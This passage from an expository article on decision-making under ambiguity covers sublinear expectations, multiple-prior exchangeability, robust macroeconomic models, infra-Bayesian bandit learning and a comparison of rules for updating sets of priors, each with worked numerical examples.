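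Under Peng's definition, *Y* is independent of *X* if observing *X* leaves the agent with the same set of distributions for *Y*. Which distribution in that set actually applies may still depend on the value of *X*. Peng (2008), in *A New Central Limit Theorem under Sublinear Expectations*, shows that *Y* can be independent of *X* without *X* being independent of *Y*.

For instance, let *X* and *Y* each have a random sign, equally likely to be plus or minus, and a size of 1 or 2 that someone chooses. If *Y* comes after *X*, the chooser can make *Y* large when *X* is positive and small when it is negative. The highest expected value of *XY*² is then ½(2 × 4) − ½(2 × 1) = 3. If *X* comes after *Y*, its sign is still equally likely to be plus or minus whatever *Y* was, so the expected value is 0. Peng's agent thus allows for an opponent who watches the results and reacts. Zhang considers the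 definition too restrictive, having proved in 2021 that it removes all ambiguity about the sequence if the capacity is also continuous.

### When only the variance is ambiguous

If the lower and upper means are equal, the average converges, but ambiguity can remain in the fluctuations around it. In *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem under Nonlinear Expectations*, Peng (2006) assumed identically distributed observations, each independent of those before it, with a mean of exactly 0, finite third moments, and a variance between $\underline\sigma^2$ and $\overline\sigma^2$. The sum of *n* observations, divided by √*n*, then converges in distribution to what Peng calls a G-normal distribution.

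To find the highest expected value of a payoff φ under this distribution, one solves a version of the heat equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\tfrac12\Big(\overline\sigma^2\,(u_{xx})^+-\underline\sigma^2\,(u_{xx})^-\Big),\qquad u(0,x)=\varphi(x)$$

The answer is *u*(1, 0). The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts of the curvature $u_{xx}$. The solution uses the high variance where the value function curves upwards, because more variance raises the value there, and the low variance where it curves downwards. If φ curves upwards everywhere, the result is an ordinary normal distribution with the highest variance.

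Suppose the standard deviation of each observation is between 1 and 2, and a contract pays the absolute value of the scaled sum. In the limit, the contract's expected value is between about 0.80 and 1.60. The agent knows that the average will converge to 0, but the gap of 0.80 between the lowest and highest expected values does not shrink as *n* grows. *Limit Laws of the Iterated Logarithm Under Sub-linear Expectations* (2026) extends another classical theorem about fluctuations to Peng's framework, this one about the largest deviations along an infinite sequence.

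### Estimating the range from frequencies

So far the interval has described the agent's beliefs, but Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, explored the idea that it could describe the source of the data. Their models of repeated experiments favour unstable frequencies, and Walley and Fine use this instability to estimate the interval.

*Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes an estimator for the lower probability of an event. The estimator computes the running frequency after each observation, ignores the early part of the record, and takes the lowest remaining frequency. It succeeds in the weak sense that the lower probability of a substantial error becomes negligible compared with the lower probability of avoiding one. In the growing-blocks example, the estimator would give about 0.418 instead of 0.4, because the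 running frequency never falls lower.

Hanqing Jin and Peng proposed cutting the record into windows and taking the lowest and highest window averages. Most windows of 1,000 tosses in the growing-blocks record lie inside a single block, so this method gives values near 0.4 and 0.6. Fang and colleagues show that, with *k* windows of *n* tosses, the expected squared overshoot beyond either end of the true interval is at most a constant times *k*/*n*. Their bound limits only overshoot, and nothing ensures that the estimates reach the ends. If the chance of heads alternates from toss to toss, every window average is close to 0.5 and the estimated interval has almost no width.

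Fierens, Rêgo and Fine proposed in 2009 comparing frequencies along subsequences that a set of rules picks out. When the probability alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, a rule that selects every second toss recovers both values. No such rule can work when someone chooses the probability for each toss by flipping a coin in secret.

### De Finetti's theorem with several likelihoods

By de Finetti's theorem, if observations are exchangeable for an agent, so that their order makes no difference to it, and the agent has a single probability for every event, its beliefs *P* must take the form

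$$P=\int \ell^{\infty}\,d\mu(\ell)$$

Here ℓ is a possible law for one toss, $\ell^\infty$ is an endless run of independent tosses with that law, and μ is the agent's prior over laws. Such an agent may be unsure of ℓ, but it is certain that every toss has the same ℓ and expects to learn it eventually.

Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, keep the assumption about order and drop the single probability. Their agent has a set of priors *M* over sets of laws *L*:

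$$\mathcal P=\Big\{\int L^{\infty}\,d\mu(L)\;:\;\mu\in M\Big\}$$

$L^\infty$ contains every run of independent tosses whose individual laws all belong to *L*. For a coin, *L* is an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent's unknown parameter is this interval rather than a single chance. De Finetti's theorem is the special case with one prior and one law in each *L*. The agent has no information that favours one toss over another, so it considers them indistinguishable, but it doesn't conclude that they are identical.

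Two bets test whether an agent draws that conclusion. The first pays ½ whether toss 1 is heads or tails. The second pays ½ if toss 1 is heads and another ½ if toss 2 is tails. If both tosses have the same unknown chance *p* of heads, the second bet has an expected value of ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½, and the agent is indifferent between the bets. If the chances can differ, the second bet's expected value can be as low as 0.4, when toss 1 favours tails and toss 2 favours heads, or as high as 0.6, when the reverse holds. A maxmin agent then prefers the first bet. Under unanimity, the agent cannot rank the second bet against sure payments between 0.4 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2.

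It seems hard to form a prior over intervals, but Epstein and Seo use a law of large numbers to make it easier when *M* contains one prior. The probability that the interval's lower end is at least 0.4 should equal the agent's utility for a bet that yields a prize of 1, in units of utility, if the running frequency eventually stays at 0.4 or above. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) also extends de Finetti's theorem, and in its version sample frequencies converge in distribution.

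### Two airlines and an airport

Epstein and Seo apply their model to a government that must build either a small or a large airport. In each market, meaning a route between two airports, a large airline and a small one simultaneously decide whether to enter. Epstein and Seo give these payoffs, with the large airline's first:

| | Small airline stays out | Small airline enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Large airline stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 − ε₂ |
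| **Large airline enters** | 2 − ε₁, 0 | θ₁ − ε₁, θ₂ − ε₂ |

The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are the same in every market, and the costs ε₁ and ε₂ vary at random. The airlines know all four figures and play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its decision alone. The government doesn't know θ.

Suppose each airline's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, with θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0.5. An airline whose cost is below its θ enters whatever its rival does, and one with a higher cost enters only if its rival stays out. Both airlines enter in 20% of markets, the large one must be alone in 20%, and the small one must be alone in 30%. In the remaining 30%, both have high costs and only one enters, but the theory does not determine which. (This example ignores the equilibrium in which both randomise.)

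The chance that the small airline enters alone could therefore be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, even if the government knows θ. If the small airport is worth 1 when the small airline enters alone and the large airport is worth 1 otherwise, a government following unanimity has no preference between them.

Past markets may not reveal θ either. Suppose that over a very long record both airlines entered in 20% of markets, the large one alone in 35%, and the small one alone in 45%. Then θ₁θ₂ must be 0.2, but θ₁ could be anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.55. Across these values, the chance that the small airline enters alone in the next market ranges from 0.16 to 0.69. Learning θ would narrow this range but not reduce it to a single value, because the government would still not understand how the airlines settle on an equilibrium.

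Epstein, Hiroaki Kaido and Seo showed in 2016 how to construct confidence regions for θ that are valid no matter how the airlines select equilibria, even if the selection varies between markets or depends on what happened in others. For each candidate θ, they compare an outcome's observed frequency with the lowest probability that θ allows for it, and they set the margin of error with a central limit theorem for capacities.

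The candidate θ₁ = 0.6, θ₂ = ⅓ also makes both airlines enter in 20% of markets, but it requires the large airline to be alone in at least 40%, and the observed share is 35%. After 100 markets the standard error is about 5 points, so the region still includes the candidate. After 1,000 it is about 1.5 points, and the region excludes it. The comparison works because no selection rule can affect the markets with only one equilibrium, and ordinary chance determines how many of those there are. More data shrinks the region, but only to the identified set.

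### What a long record can rule out

These laws of large numbers describe what an agent expects before it sees any data, and none of them includes an updating rule. As Maccheroni and Marinacci put it, a Bayesian believes the averages will tend to a given number, while their agent believes only that the averages will end up within an interval.

Zhang's theorem covers both an agent that is sure the coin's chance of heads is fixed, as with the fixed urn, and one that allows the chance to vary from toss to toss, as with the refilled urns. Both agents are certain that the long-run frequency of heads will lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but only the first agent's gap for the next toss can close as it learns.

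Under these laws, data can still refute some intervals. A frequency that keeps swinging between 0.42 and 0.58 rules out every interval that does not contain both figures, including the single point 0.5. A frequency that settles at 0.5 rules out an interval such as 0.55 to 0.7, but is compatible with 0.5 alone, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0 to 1. Long-run frequencies can therefore show that an interval is too narrow, but never that it is too wide. To justify a narrow interval, an agent needs something besides frequencies, such as knowledge of how the tosses are generated or a principled preference for simpler explanations.

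## What if the environment can change in unforeseen ways?

An agent that knows what generates its observations can justify a narrow interval, but its knowledge may go out of date. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 90% of a very long series of tosses. Its owner now announces that before every toss, with probability *h*, he will replace the current coin with another, but he says nothing about the other coins.

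If he keeps the old coin, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.9. If he replaces it, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall, it lies between

$$0.9(1-h)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.9(1-h)+h$$

so the width of the range is *h*. If *h* is 0.1, the range runs from 0.81 to 0.91. Before the announcement, an agent following the unanimity rule preferred a bet on heads to a sure 0.85. Now it has no preference between them.

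The gap is wider for later tosses, because the original coin becomes less likely to survive until then:

| Toss | Chance that the original coin is still in use | Range for heads |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 0.9 | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| 10th | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| 50th | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.999 |

If the owner says only that *h* is at most 0.1, the ranges stay the same, since both ends come from the highest permitted chance of replacement.

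### Three people watching the same coin

Ana knows that *h* is 0.1 and that the owner draws new coins at random from a bag in which the average chance of heads is 0.5. Her probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Replacements will keep surprising her however long she watches, so she faces lasting risk, but she faces no ambiguity because she knows the law behind them.

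Ben knows there is a bag but not what it contains, so he has a set of priors over its contents. Each replacement is a draw from a fixed collection, so Marinacci's theorem about balls in an urn applies here too. In the imprecise beta model with a strength of 2, Ben's probability that the next new coin lands heads on its first toss has a range of width 2/(*r* + 2) after *r* replacements. A new coin appears with probability *h*, so this range adds *h* times its width to his gap for the next toss. The addition falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.02 after 8 replacements and 0.002 after 98.

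Ben can also learn *h*, even if he can't see when the owner replaces the coin. If the coins in the bag differ, tosses close together resemble each other more than tosses far apart, and Ben can infer *h* from how quickly the correlation falls as the tosses get further apart. If *h* is 0.1, the correlation falls by 10% with each extra toss of separation.

Cara has only a set of laws that might govern the replacements, and she doesn't assume that there is a bag. Under some of these laws, past coins carry no information about the next one, as with the refilled urns. After a thousand replacements, her gap for the next toss is still 0.1, even when she knows the bias of the coin in use.

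So change alone does not keep a gap open. If the changes follow a stable law, an agent that looks for the law will eventually learn it. Ambiguity lasts only if the changes do not repeat a pattern or the agent does not trust the patterns it has seen.

The same distinction matters for changes that have never happened. Suppose the owner made no announcement and there has been no replacement in a thousand tosses. If Ben believes the chance of a replacement is fixed, his highest probability for one before the next toss is 2/1,002, and his gap is about 0.002. If Cara believes this chance can jump without warning, the absence of a replacement so far does not reassure her.

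Ben's assumption fails too if the owner sometimes changes the bag. He could look for a law that governs the bags, but he would have much less data. With *h* at 0.1, 10,000 tosses include about 1,000 replacements. If the owner changes the bag after every hundred replacements, Ben has seen ten bags, and his range for the first toss from a new bag has a width of 2/12, or 0.17. If the bags come from a cupboard that the owner restocks after every ten bags, Ben has seen only one stock of bags. An agent that believes in a stable law at some level can close its gap in principle, but it has the least data about the rarest changes, which may also be the largest.

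### Two models of economic growth

Economists have faced this problem with national statistics. *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a consumer who considers two models of growth in American consumption. In the first, growth in one quarter is only weakly related to growth in the next. In the second, growth has a slow-moving component, so a bad spell can last many years. Both models fit the data from 1948 to 2009 so well that the data do not show which is right.

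The consumer gives both models positive probability but distrusts those probabilities, and slants them towards whichever model makes the future look worse, so that good news looks temporary and bad news looks lasting. Hansen and Sargent call these beliefs fragile because the slant shifts as news arrives. They use this slant to explain why a consumer might act as if almost certain of the slow-moving model, even while knowing that the evidence is indecisive.

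The parameter values in Hansen and Sargent's *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022) show why the models are so hard to separate. Random noise in quarterly growth has a standard deviation of about 0.48 percentage points. The slow-moving component has a standard deviation of only about 0.16 points and takes about 12 years to return halfway to its average, so 62 years of data cover just five of these half-lives. But if the component is now one standard deviation below its average, consumption will eventually be about 11% lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss that the model without the component does not predict.

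This consumer's doubts are slow to fade, not permanent. If one of two fixed models is true, a long enough record will favour it.

### Parameters that drift without a law

In Hansen and Sargent's 2022 paper, the doubts can be permanent. They separate three kinds of uncertainty: risk within a model, ambiguity about which model is best, and the suspicion that all the models are wrong. They also let a model's parameters vary over time. Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha had earlier combined several models using weights that follow a stochastic process. An econometrician can estimate that process, as Ben estimates the contents of the bag. Hansen and Sargent's decision maker is closer to Cara. It knows that the parameters stay inside a certain region but has no probabilities for how they move within it, so past data do not shrink the region for the next period.

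They choose the region using relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the true parameters lay on the edge of the smaller of the two regions they plot, the data would shift the log odds against the baseline by an average of 0.00125 per quarter. After 62 years, the odds would typically have shifted by a factor of only 1.4. A shift by a factor of 20 would take about 600 years, even if the parameters stayed constant.

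In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020), the investor especially fears that low growth will persist and that high growth will not. No single constant value for persistence is the worst case in both situations, so it matters that persistence can change over time.

An agent that guards against every conceivable change, however, may have to consider models that are far from its main one. Suppose it will read one of 100 equally likely reports and then watch a coin toss that its main model treats as fair. A rival model differs only in making heads certain after report 1. Its relative entropy is just 0.007, so even a strict limit on relative entropy would allow it, along with similar rivals for the other 99 reports. But if the agent lets the prediction after each report come from a different rival, it must also allow a model in which heads is certain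 after every report. The relative entropy of that model is 0.69, a hundred times as high.

Hansen and Sargent show that such combinations can allow a vast set of models and make decisions implausibly cautious. They therefore replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows as a model moves away from the ones the agent takes seriously. Under the unanimity rule, the effect of such a vast set would resemble belief inertia, because an agent that thinks anything might change has almost no preferences.

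### Confidence that rises and falls

In a 2011 draft of *Ambiguous Business Cycles*, Ilut and Schneider built a model in which ambiguity lasts even though people know a good deal about long-run frequencies. Productivity in each period is the sum of an ordinary random shock and a component μ that people do not understand. People know that, over a long record, the values of μ have the same frequencies as independent draws from a normal distribution. They do not know its current value, and statistical methods can't reveal it in time to help, so they consider a range of values from −*a* to *a*.

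Ilut and Schneider limit *a* by requiring that μ fall outside the range only rarely, for example 5% of the time. If productivity has a standard deviation of 1% and people attribute a tenth of its variance to μ, then *a* is at most about 0.63%.

The value of *a* changes with people's confidence. In a simple version of the model, output depends on work done one period earlier, and people follow the maxmin rule. When *a* rises, they act as if they had received bad news about productivity. If they are sufficiently willing to work less when work pays less, hours and output fall even though productivity has not changed. Ilut and Schneider (2014) measured confidence by the disagreement among professional forecasts. Shocks to productivity and confidence together explained about two thirds of business-cycle movements in the main economic aggregates, and confidence accounted for about 70% of that share.

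This is evidence that the model fits the economy, but it doesn't show that people could never learn more. Someone who knew the long-run frequencies of μ could treat its next value as a random draw and would then have a single probability for next period's productivity. The data would look the same whether or not people could do this.

### Acting well without knowing the law

Online learning theory, a branch of computer science, instead studies how well an agent can do against any sequence of events, including one that an opponent chooses. The usual measure is regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned.

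Suppose an agent guesses heads or tails before each of 10,000 tosses. A standard method gives each option a weight, reduces that weight whenever the option would have been wrong, and picks an option at random in proportion to the weights. With well-chosen reductions, the agent's expected number of correct guesses is at most 59 below what it would get by always guessing the side that comes up more often, whatever the sequence. The agent doesn't need to assign probabilities to the tosses or have a theory of how the coin might change.

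Low regret can still mean poor results. If the first 5,000 tosses land heads and the rest land tails, each fixed option is right only half the time. The agent can guard against this by comparing itself with strategies that switch at most once, at any point. There are 20,000 of these, and the bound on regret rises only to about 223, so the agent can expect at least 9,777 correct guesses even though it did not foresee the change. But if the strategies may switch 1,000 times, the bound rises to about 4,000, and the guarantee is not much better than guessing at random.

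None of this closes a preference gap, because the agent still has no single probability for the next toss. The method lets it choose despite the gap, provided it faces many similar choices. For a single toss, the bound is 0.59 of a correct guess, and guessing at random does better than that.

### Learning the limits of what can happen

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of one. The agent tries to learn which set describes its environment, without expecting to learn how the environment will behave within that set.

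*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this idea to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees the outcome. Each option has a fixed but unknown set of outcome distributions. In every round, nature can pick any distribution from the set, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far.

One example is a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood make a stable average number of leisure trips, but they divide them between the beach and the cinema unpredictably, depending on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The program can learn the average number of trips but not how residents will divide them. Kosoy proves that the program's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds.

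Regret here is measured against the best reward that the program could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start, which is a weaker standard than the best fixed setting in hindsight. The result also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true and that the hypotheses have a linear structure. For instance, a hypothesis may fix the expected total number of trips, but it may not just set a limit on that number. Kosoy reports that simple problems whose hypotheses are inequalities often have poor guarantees.

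The algorithm combines optimism about which hypothesis is true with pessimism about what will happen under it. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a bet on heads and a sure 0.5. One hypothesis puts the chance of heads between 0.6 and 0.9, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.9. Under unanimity, an agent that admits both has no preference. An optimistic agent takes the bet, because the chance of heads is at least 0.6 under the narrower hypothesis, and keeps betting until heads become too rare for that hypothesis. If they never do, it keeps earning at least about 0.6 per round, even though no record of frequencies could rule out the wider interval.

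In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the theory to a much wider class of problems. They argue that an agent in the physical world cannot expect its hypotheses to include an exact description of that world, which is far more complex than the agent. A partial description is easier to get right. They suggest three possible applications. A household robot could have precise probabilities for its own movements and for objects, but only sets of probabilities for the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. A self-driving car meets new kinds of objects as it moves between districts, and a trading system faces rivals who study its past trades. Appel and Kosoy prove theorems and do not report trials of deployed systems.

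For tasks divided into episodes, their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while an earlier bound grew with that number's two-thirds power. After a million episodes, those factors are 1,000 and 10,000. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same bound.

### Two ways to be wrong about what is possible

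*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) drops probabilities. In each round, the agent predicts a set of possible outcomes. It makes an overconfidence mistake if the actual outcome is not in the set, and an underconfidence mistake if the set includes an outcome that the true hypothesis rules out. When predicting a car's motion, for example, the agent can learn what physics allows without learning what the driver will do.

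In a simple case, an agent faces eight switches. One always turns on a lamp, and each of the others may or may not. If the agent predicts "on or off" every time, it will never be surprised, but it will be underconfident whenever someone uses the reliable switch. It does better if it treats every switch as reliable until that switch fails, which limits it to seven mistakes.

Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best agent makes in the worst case for any class of hypotheses either stays below a fixed limit, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Like the bandit work, this result requires one of the hypotheses to be true.

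Even when the agent's mistakes stay below a fixed limit, it may never learn everything that can happen. If an unreliable switch happens to work every time, the agent will keep predicting that it must work. Its gap for a bet on the lamp will have closed, even though the switch can still fail on the next try.

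## How much depends on the updating rule?

Even with the environment and the data held fixed, the updating rule alone can make an agent misjudge how much doubt is warranted. An agent that has only ever seen a switch work may stop doubting it too soon, while another may keep a doubt that its data have already resolved.

The main updating rules differ in how readily the agent discards priors. In the urn B example, the agent's probabilities that the urn holds 60 black balls rather than 40 range from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the first ball drawn is black.

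| Rule | Priors kept for "60" | Chance that the next ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian updating | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Relative maximum likelihood, halfway | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Threshold rule, α = 0.9 | 0.52 to 0.8 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| Maximum-likelihood updating | 0.8 | 0.57 |

The threshold rule is Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test, applied here to priors alone. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, instead shrinks the whole set of priors by a chosen proportion towards those that fit the data best. This is full Bayesian updating when the set doesn't shrink at all, and maximum-likelihood updating when it shrinks completely.

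Each rule can be derived from axioms. Pires's axiom for full Bayesian updating links choices after a signal to choices before it. Suppose the agent would value some bet at *c* after seeing a black ball. Then, before the draw, it must be indifferent between a sure *c* and a contract that gives it the bet if the ball is black and pays *c* if the ball is red. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991), the working paper behind their 1993 article, derives maximum-likelihood updating for agents whose beliefs can be represented both by a set of priors and by a capacity. Their agent compares bets after a signal as if any other signal would have brought the best possible prize. Cheng supplied an axiom for maxmin agents in general.

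These axioms describe what following a rule amounts to but give little reason to pick one rule over another. Lin (2024), in *Updating under Imprecise Information*, proposes a rule that includes both extremes and says it is not entirely clear why anyone would adopt either. In Suleymanov's (2021) *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, the agent has a benchmark prior that guides its choices and a set of plausible priors. When news arrives, the agent replaces the benchmark with a plausible prior that best explains the news, then applies Bayes' rule to it. This agent always acts on one probability, so it never has a preference gap.

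For urn B, the updating rule affects only how fast the gap closes. Each composition has a single likelihood, so the posteriors converge whichever of these priors the agent keeps. When the agent allows several likelihoods for the same hypothesis, the rule can also affect the long-run result.

### How the best-fitting theory can be wrong

In the February 2026 revision of *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, Cheng describes a streaming service deciding how prominently to recommend a film. Either every user likes the film with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, and the service can't tell which of those two probabilities applies to which user. An aggressive recommendation yields 2 if a user likes the film and −1 otherwise. A mild one yields ½ if the user likes it and 0 otherwise.

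A maxmin service that ignored its data would treat 1/3 as the worst case for both options. The aggressive recommendation then has an expected payoff of 0 and the mild one has 1/6, so the service would recommend the film mildly.

Now suppose the true chance of a user liking the film is 1/3, and 100 of the first 300 users liked it. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the service looks for the process that made these responses most probable. It can suppose that everyone who liked the film was certain to like it, and that everyone who disliked it had a 3/5 chance of liking it. This explanation gives one like and two dislikes a probability of 1 × 0.4² = 0.16, compared with (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148 under the true process. Over 300 users, the false explanation makes the responses about 2,200 times as probable as the true one does. The service therefore discards the truth, takes 3/5 as its new worst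 case and recommends aggressively. Its expected payoff is 0, when it would have earned 1/6 by ignoring the data.

The updating rule favors the false story because the service can choose a new probability for every user after seeing the response. Cheng connects this to a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott discovered in 1948, in which each observation has its own unknown parameter and maximum-likelihood estimates can be wrong however large the sample. Epstein and Schneider's threshold rule and Cheng's 2019 rule can fail in the same way.

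In this example, full Bayesian updating keeps the true process in the set. But users' responses are independent under every process in it, so the service learns nothing about the next user from past responses. If users like the film with probability 3/5, the service will keep recommending it mildly and earn 0.3 per user when it could have earned 0.8.

Cheng's alternative is the empirical distribution method. The agent keeps a process if the average of the probabilities it assigned is close to the frequency observed. With $p_i$ for the chance that user *i* likes the film, $\hat p_n$ for the share of the first *n* users who did, and ε for a tolerance chosen in advance, a process survives if

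$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-\hat p_n\Big|<\varepsilon$$

If a third of users liked the film, only the process with a constant 1/3 passes, provided the tolerance is small enough. The false story fails because its average probability is (1/3) × 1 + (2/3) × 3/5 ≈ 0.73. If the share who liked the film is 3/5 or more, the constant 1/3 fails and the service recommends aggressively. With probability 1, the true process eventually passes and keeps passing. This follows from the law of large numbers for independent draws, which does not require the draws to share one distribution.

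The example also contains a preference gap. Before any data, the expected payoff of the aggressive recommendation minus that of the mild one ranges from −1/6 to 3/2, so a service following unanimity has no preference between them. Full Bayesian updating never closes this gap. Maximum likelihood eventually closes it in favour of the aggressive recommendation, whichever process is true, while Cheng's method closes it in favour of the recommendation that is better under the true process.

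### When is a revision sure to help?

Cheng judges a rule by comparing the maxmin choice an agent makes after revising its set with the one it would have made without revising, evaluating both under the true process. Cheng's first theorem generalises the film example. Suppose the true process's predictions about the future lie outside the revised set, even after adding all mixtures of the processes in it. Then the revision leads the agent to choose worse in at least one choice between a sure payment and an uncertain option.

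Keeping the truth in the set is therefore necessary, and for some decisions it is also enough. Cheng calls a decision problem monotone if every option's payoff is a common payoff multiplied by some non-negative number, plus a constant. Examples are choosing how much to stake on one event and choosing between the aggressive and mild recommendations. In such problems, all the options have the same worst case. A smaller set that still contains the truth brings that worst case closer to the truth without passing it, so the new choice is never worse than the old one and is sometimes better.

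Outside this class, even a correct revision can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the service must either include the film in its recommendations or remove it. Including it yields 1 if a user likes it and −1 otherwise, while removing it yields 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 otherwise. Without data, a maxmin service removes the film, because the worst-case expected payoff is −1/3 for inclusion and 0 for removal. After learning, correctly, that each user's probability of liking the film is 3/5 or 1, the service includes it, because the worst case for inclusion is now 1/5 and the worst case for removal is still 0. If the probability is 3/5 for everyone, inclusion yields 1/5 on average, while removal would have yielded 2/5.

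Cheng proves that no method can rule out such losses in every decision problem unless the data effectively identify the true process. Still, an agent that keeps the true process among those it considers possible never earns less than the payoff its original choice guaranteed, which in this case was 0.

The second film decision turns out differently under unanimity. If the probability is 3/5, removal is better by 0.2, and if it is 1, inclusion is better by 1. The service therefore has no preference and no reason in the data to change what it is already doing. If an agent prefers one option to another only when that option is better under every process in its set, and the true process is in the set, then any preference it forms is correct. For such an agent, a revision that keeps the true process in the set can close preference gaps only in favor of the better option. That seems a strong reason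 to pair unanimity with a rule like Cheng's, at least for an agent that can wait.

With a finite sample, an agent can't be sure of keeping the true process unless it keeps every process. Cheng's test keeps the true one with a chosen probability in large samples. The agent builds an ordinary confidence interval as if all tosses had the same chance of heads, then keeps every process whose average chance lies inside it. This is safe because the number of heads varies less when the chances differ from toss to toss than when they all equal the average.

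For example, let the chance of heads be 0.9θ + 0.1ψ, where θ is fixed and ψ may take any value from 0 to 1 on each toss. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the usual 95% interval for the average chance runs from 0.50 to 0.69, and the agent's range for the next toss adds 0.1 at each end, giving 0.40 to 0.79. If the frequency stays at 60%, unlimited data would narrow the range to 0.5 to 0.7. Half of that width comes from the unknown ψ on the next toss, and half from θ, because a frequency of 60% fits any θ from 0.56 to 0.67. Under a threshold rule, the agent would settle on a single θ and a range of 0.56 to 0.66, which excludes some chances of heads that the next toss may have.

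### Three rules and the refilled urns

The rules differ more clearly on the refilled urns, where the coin ball stays the same and the other four balls change before every draw. The table shows which coin-ball colours each rule keeps after a very large number of draws, and the resulting range of probabilities for black on the next draw. The entries are new calculations from the rules' definitions, not results from the papers.

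| Share of black draws | Full Bayesian updating | Cheng's method | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | both colours, 0.2 to 0.8 | both colours, 0.2 to 0.8 | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 65% | both colours, 0.2 to 0.8 | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 75% | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 | black only, 0.4 to 0.8 |

With Cheng's method, the agent considers only which long-run shares of black draws each colour allows. A black coin ball allows any share from 40% to 80%, and a white one allows any share from 20% to 60%. The agent therefore keeps both colours as possibilities when the share is between 40% and 60%. The method does not use the fact that a fair coin toss chose the ball.

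With full Bayesian updating, the agent keeps both colours for any share of black draws from about 29% to 71%. At 65%, it therefore keeps white even though the data have refuted it. Even with three other black balls in every urn, a white coin ball would give only 60% black draws, and 6,500 in 10,000 would be ten standard deviations too many. Yet an agent that assumes three other black balls in every urn still ends up nearly certain of white, because 65% is below the 71% at which that theory starts to favour black. The rule keeps this theory even though it fits the data badly with either colour of coin ball.

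Epstein and Schneider's threshold rule has the opposite defect. A record of 55% black draws fits either colour of coin ball perfectly, but the agent discards white because black gives the record a higher likelihood when each urn's other balls may be chosen to match the ball drawn from it. With α at 0.1 and 66 black balls in 120 draws, no surviving theory makes white the more likely colour for the coin ball. If the coin ball is in fact white, the agent will eventually prefer a bet on black to a sure 0.35, although an urn with only one black ball would win that bet just 20% of the time.

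The range for the next draw is at least 0.4 wide under every rule, because past draws carry no information about the next administrator's choice.

Heyen objects that discarding theories in hindsight can contradict ambiguity aversion, and this also happens with these urns. Suppose the agent draws one white ball from the known urn and one from a refilled urn, and can bet that the coin ball in either is black. The chance that it is black is now 0.40 in the known urn and between 0.33 and 0.43 in the refilled urn, depending on the filling. A maxmin agent that keeps every theory values the refilled bet at 0.33 and prefers the known urn. Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the filling that made a white ball most likely, the one with a single other black ball. It then values the refilled bet at 0.43 and prefers the refilled urn, even though it knows less about that urn.

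Any threshold above about 0.71 has the same effect after one draw. A threshold of 0.1 avoids it then, but after 20 draws, 12 of them black, it also excludes the theory that every urn held two other black balls, as the known urn did. Full Bayesian updating cannot produce this reversal, because it always keeps the known urn's filling in the set, and the worst case can't be better than that filling.

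### When the agent keeps too much

The example of thermometers with unknown and varying precision shows most clearly what an agent can lose by keeping every theory. With Cheng's method, the agent keeps only temperatures close to the plain average of the readings. Cheng proves that the true temperature stays in this set with probability 1 for any tolerance, however small.

In the 20-degree room, full Bayesian updating left an almost maximal gap for a bet that the temperature is above 20.3 degrees, even after 10,000 readings. Cheng's method closes the gap because the average of that many readings has a standard error of at most 0.02 degrees. The gap would remain if each thermometer could also be biased by up to half a degree in an unknown direction. The average could then settle anywhere within half a degree of the truth, and the agent's range would stay a full degree wide.

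Ambiguity can last even with a single urn whose contents never change. Zimper and Ma designed the updating rule in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* to allow this, because people in an experiment had kept violating Savage's sure-thing principle after a chance to learn. Their agent scores each prior by the average log-likelihood of the urn compositions that prior puts weight on. It keeps the priors whose scores are close enough to the best, and a "stubbornness" parameter sets how close they must be.

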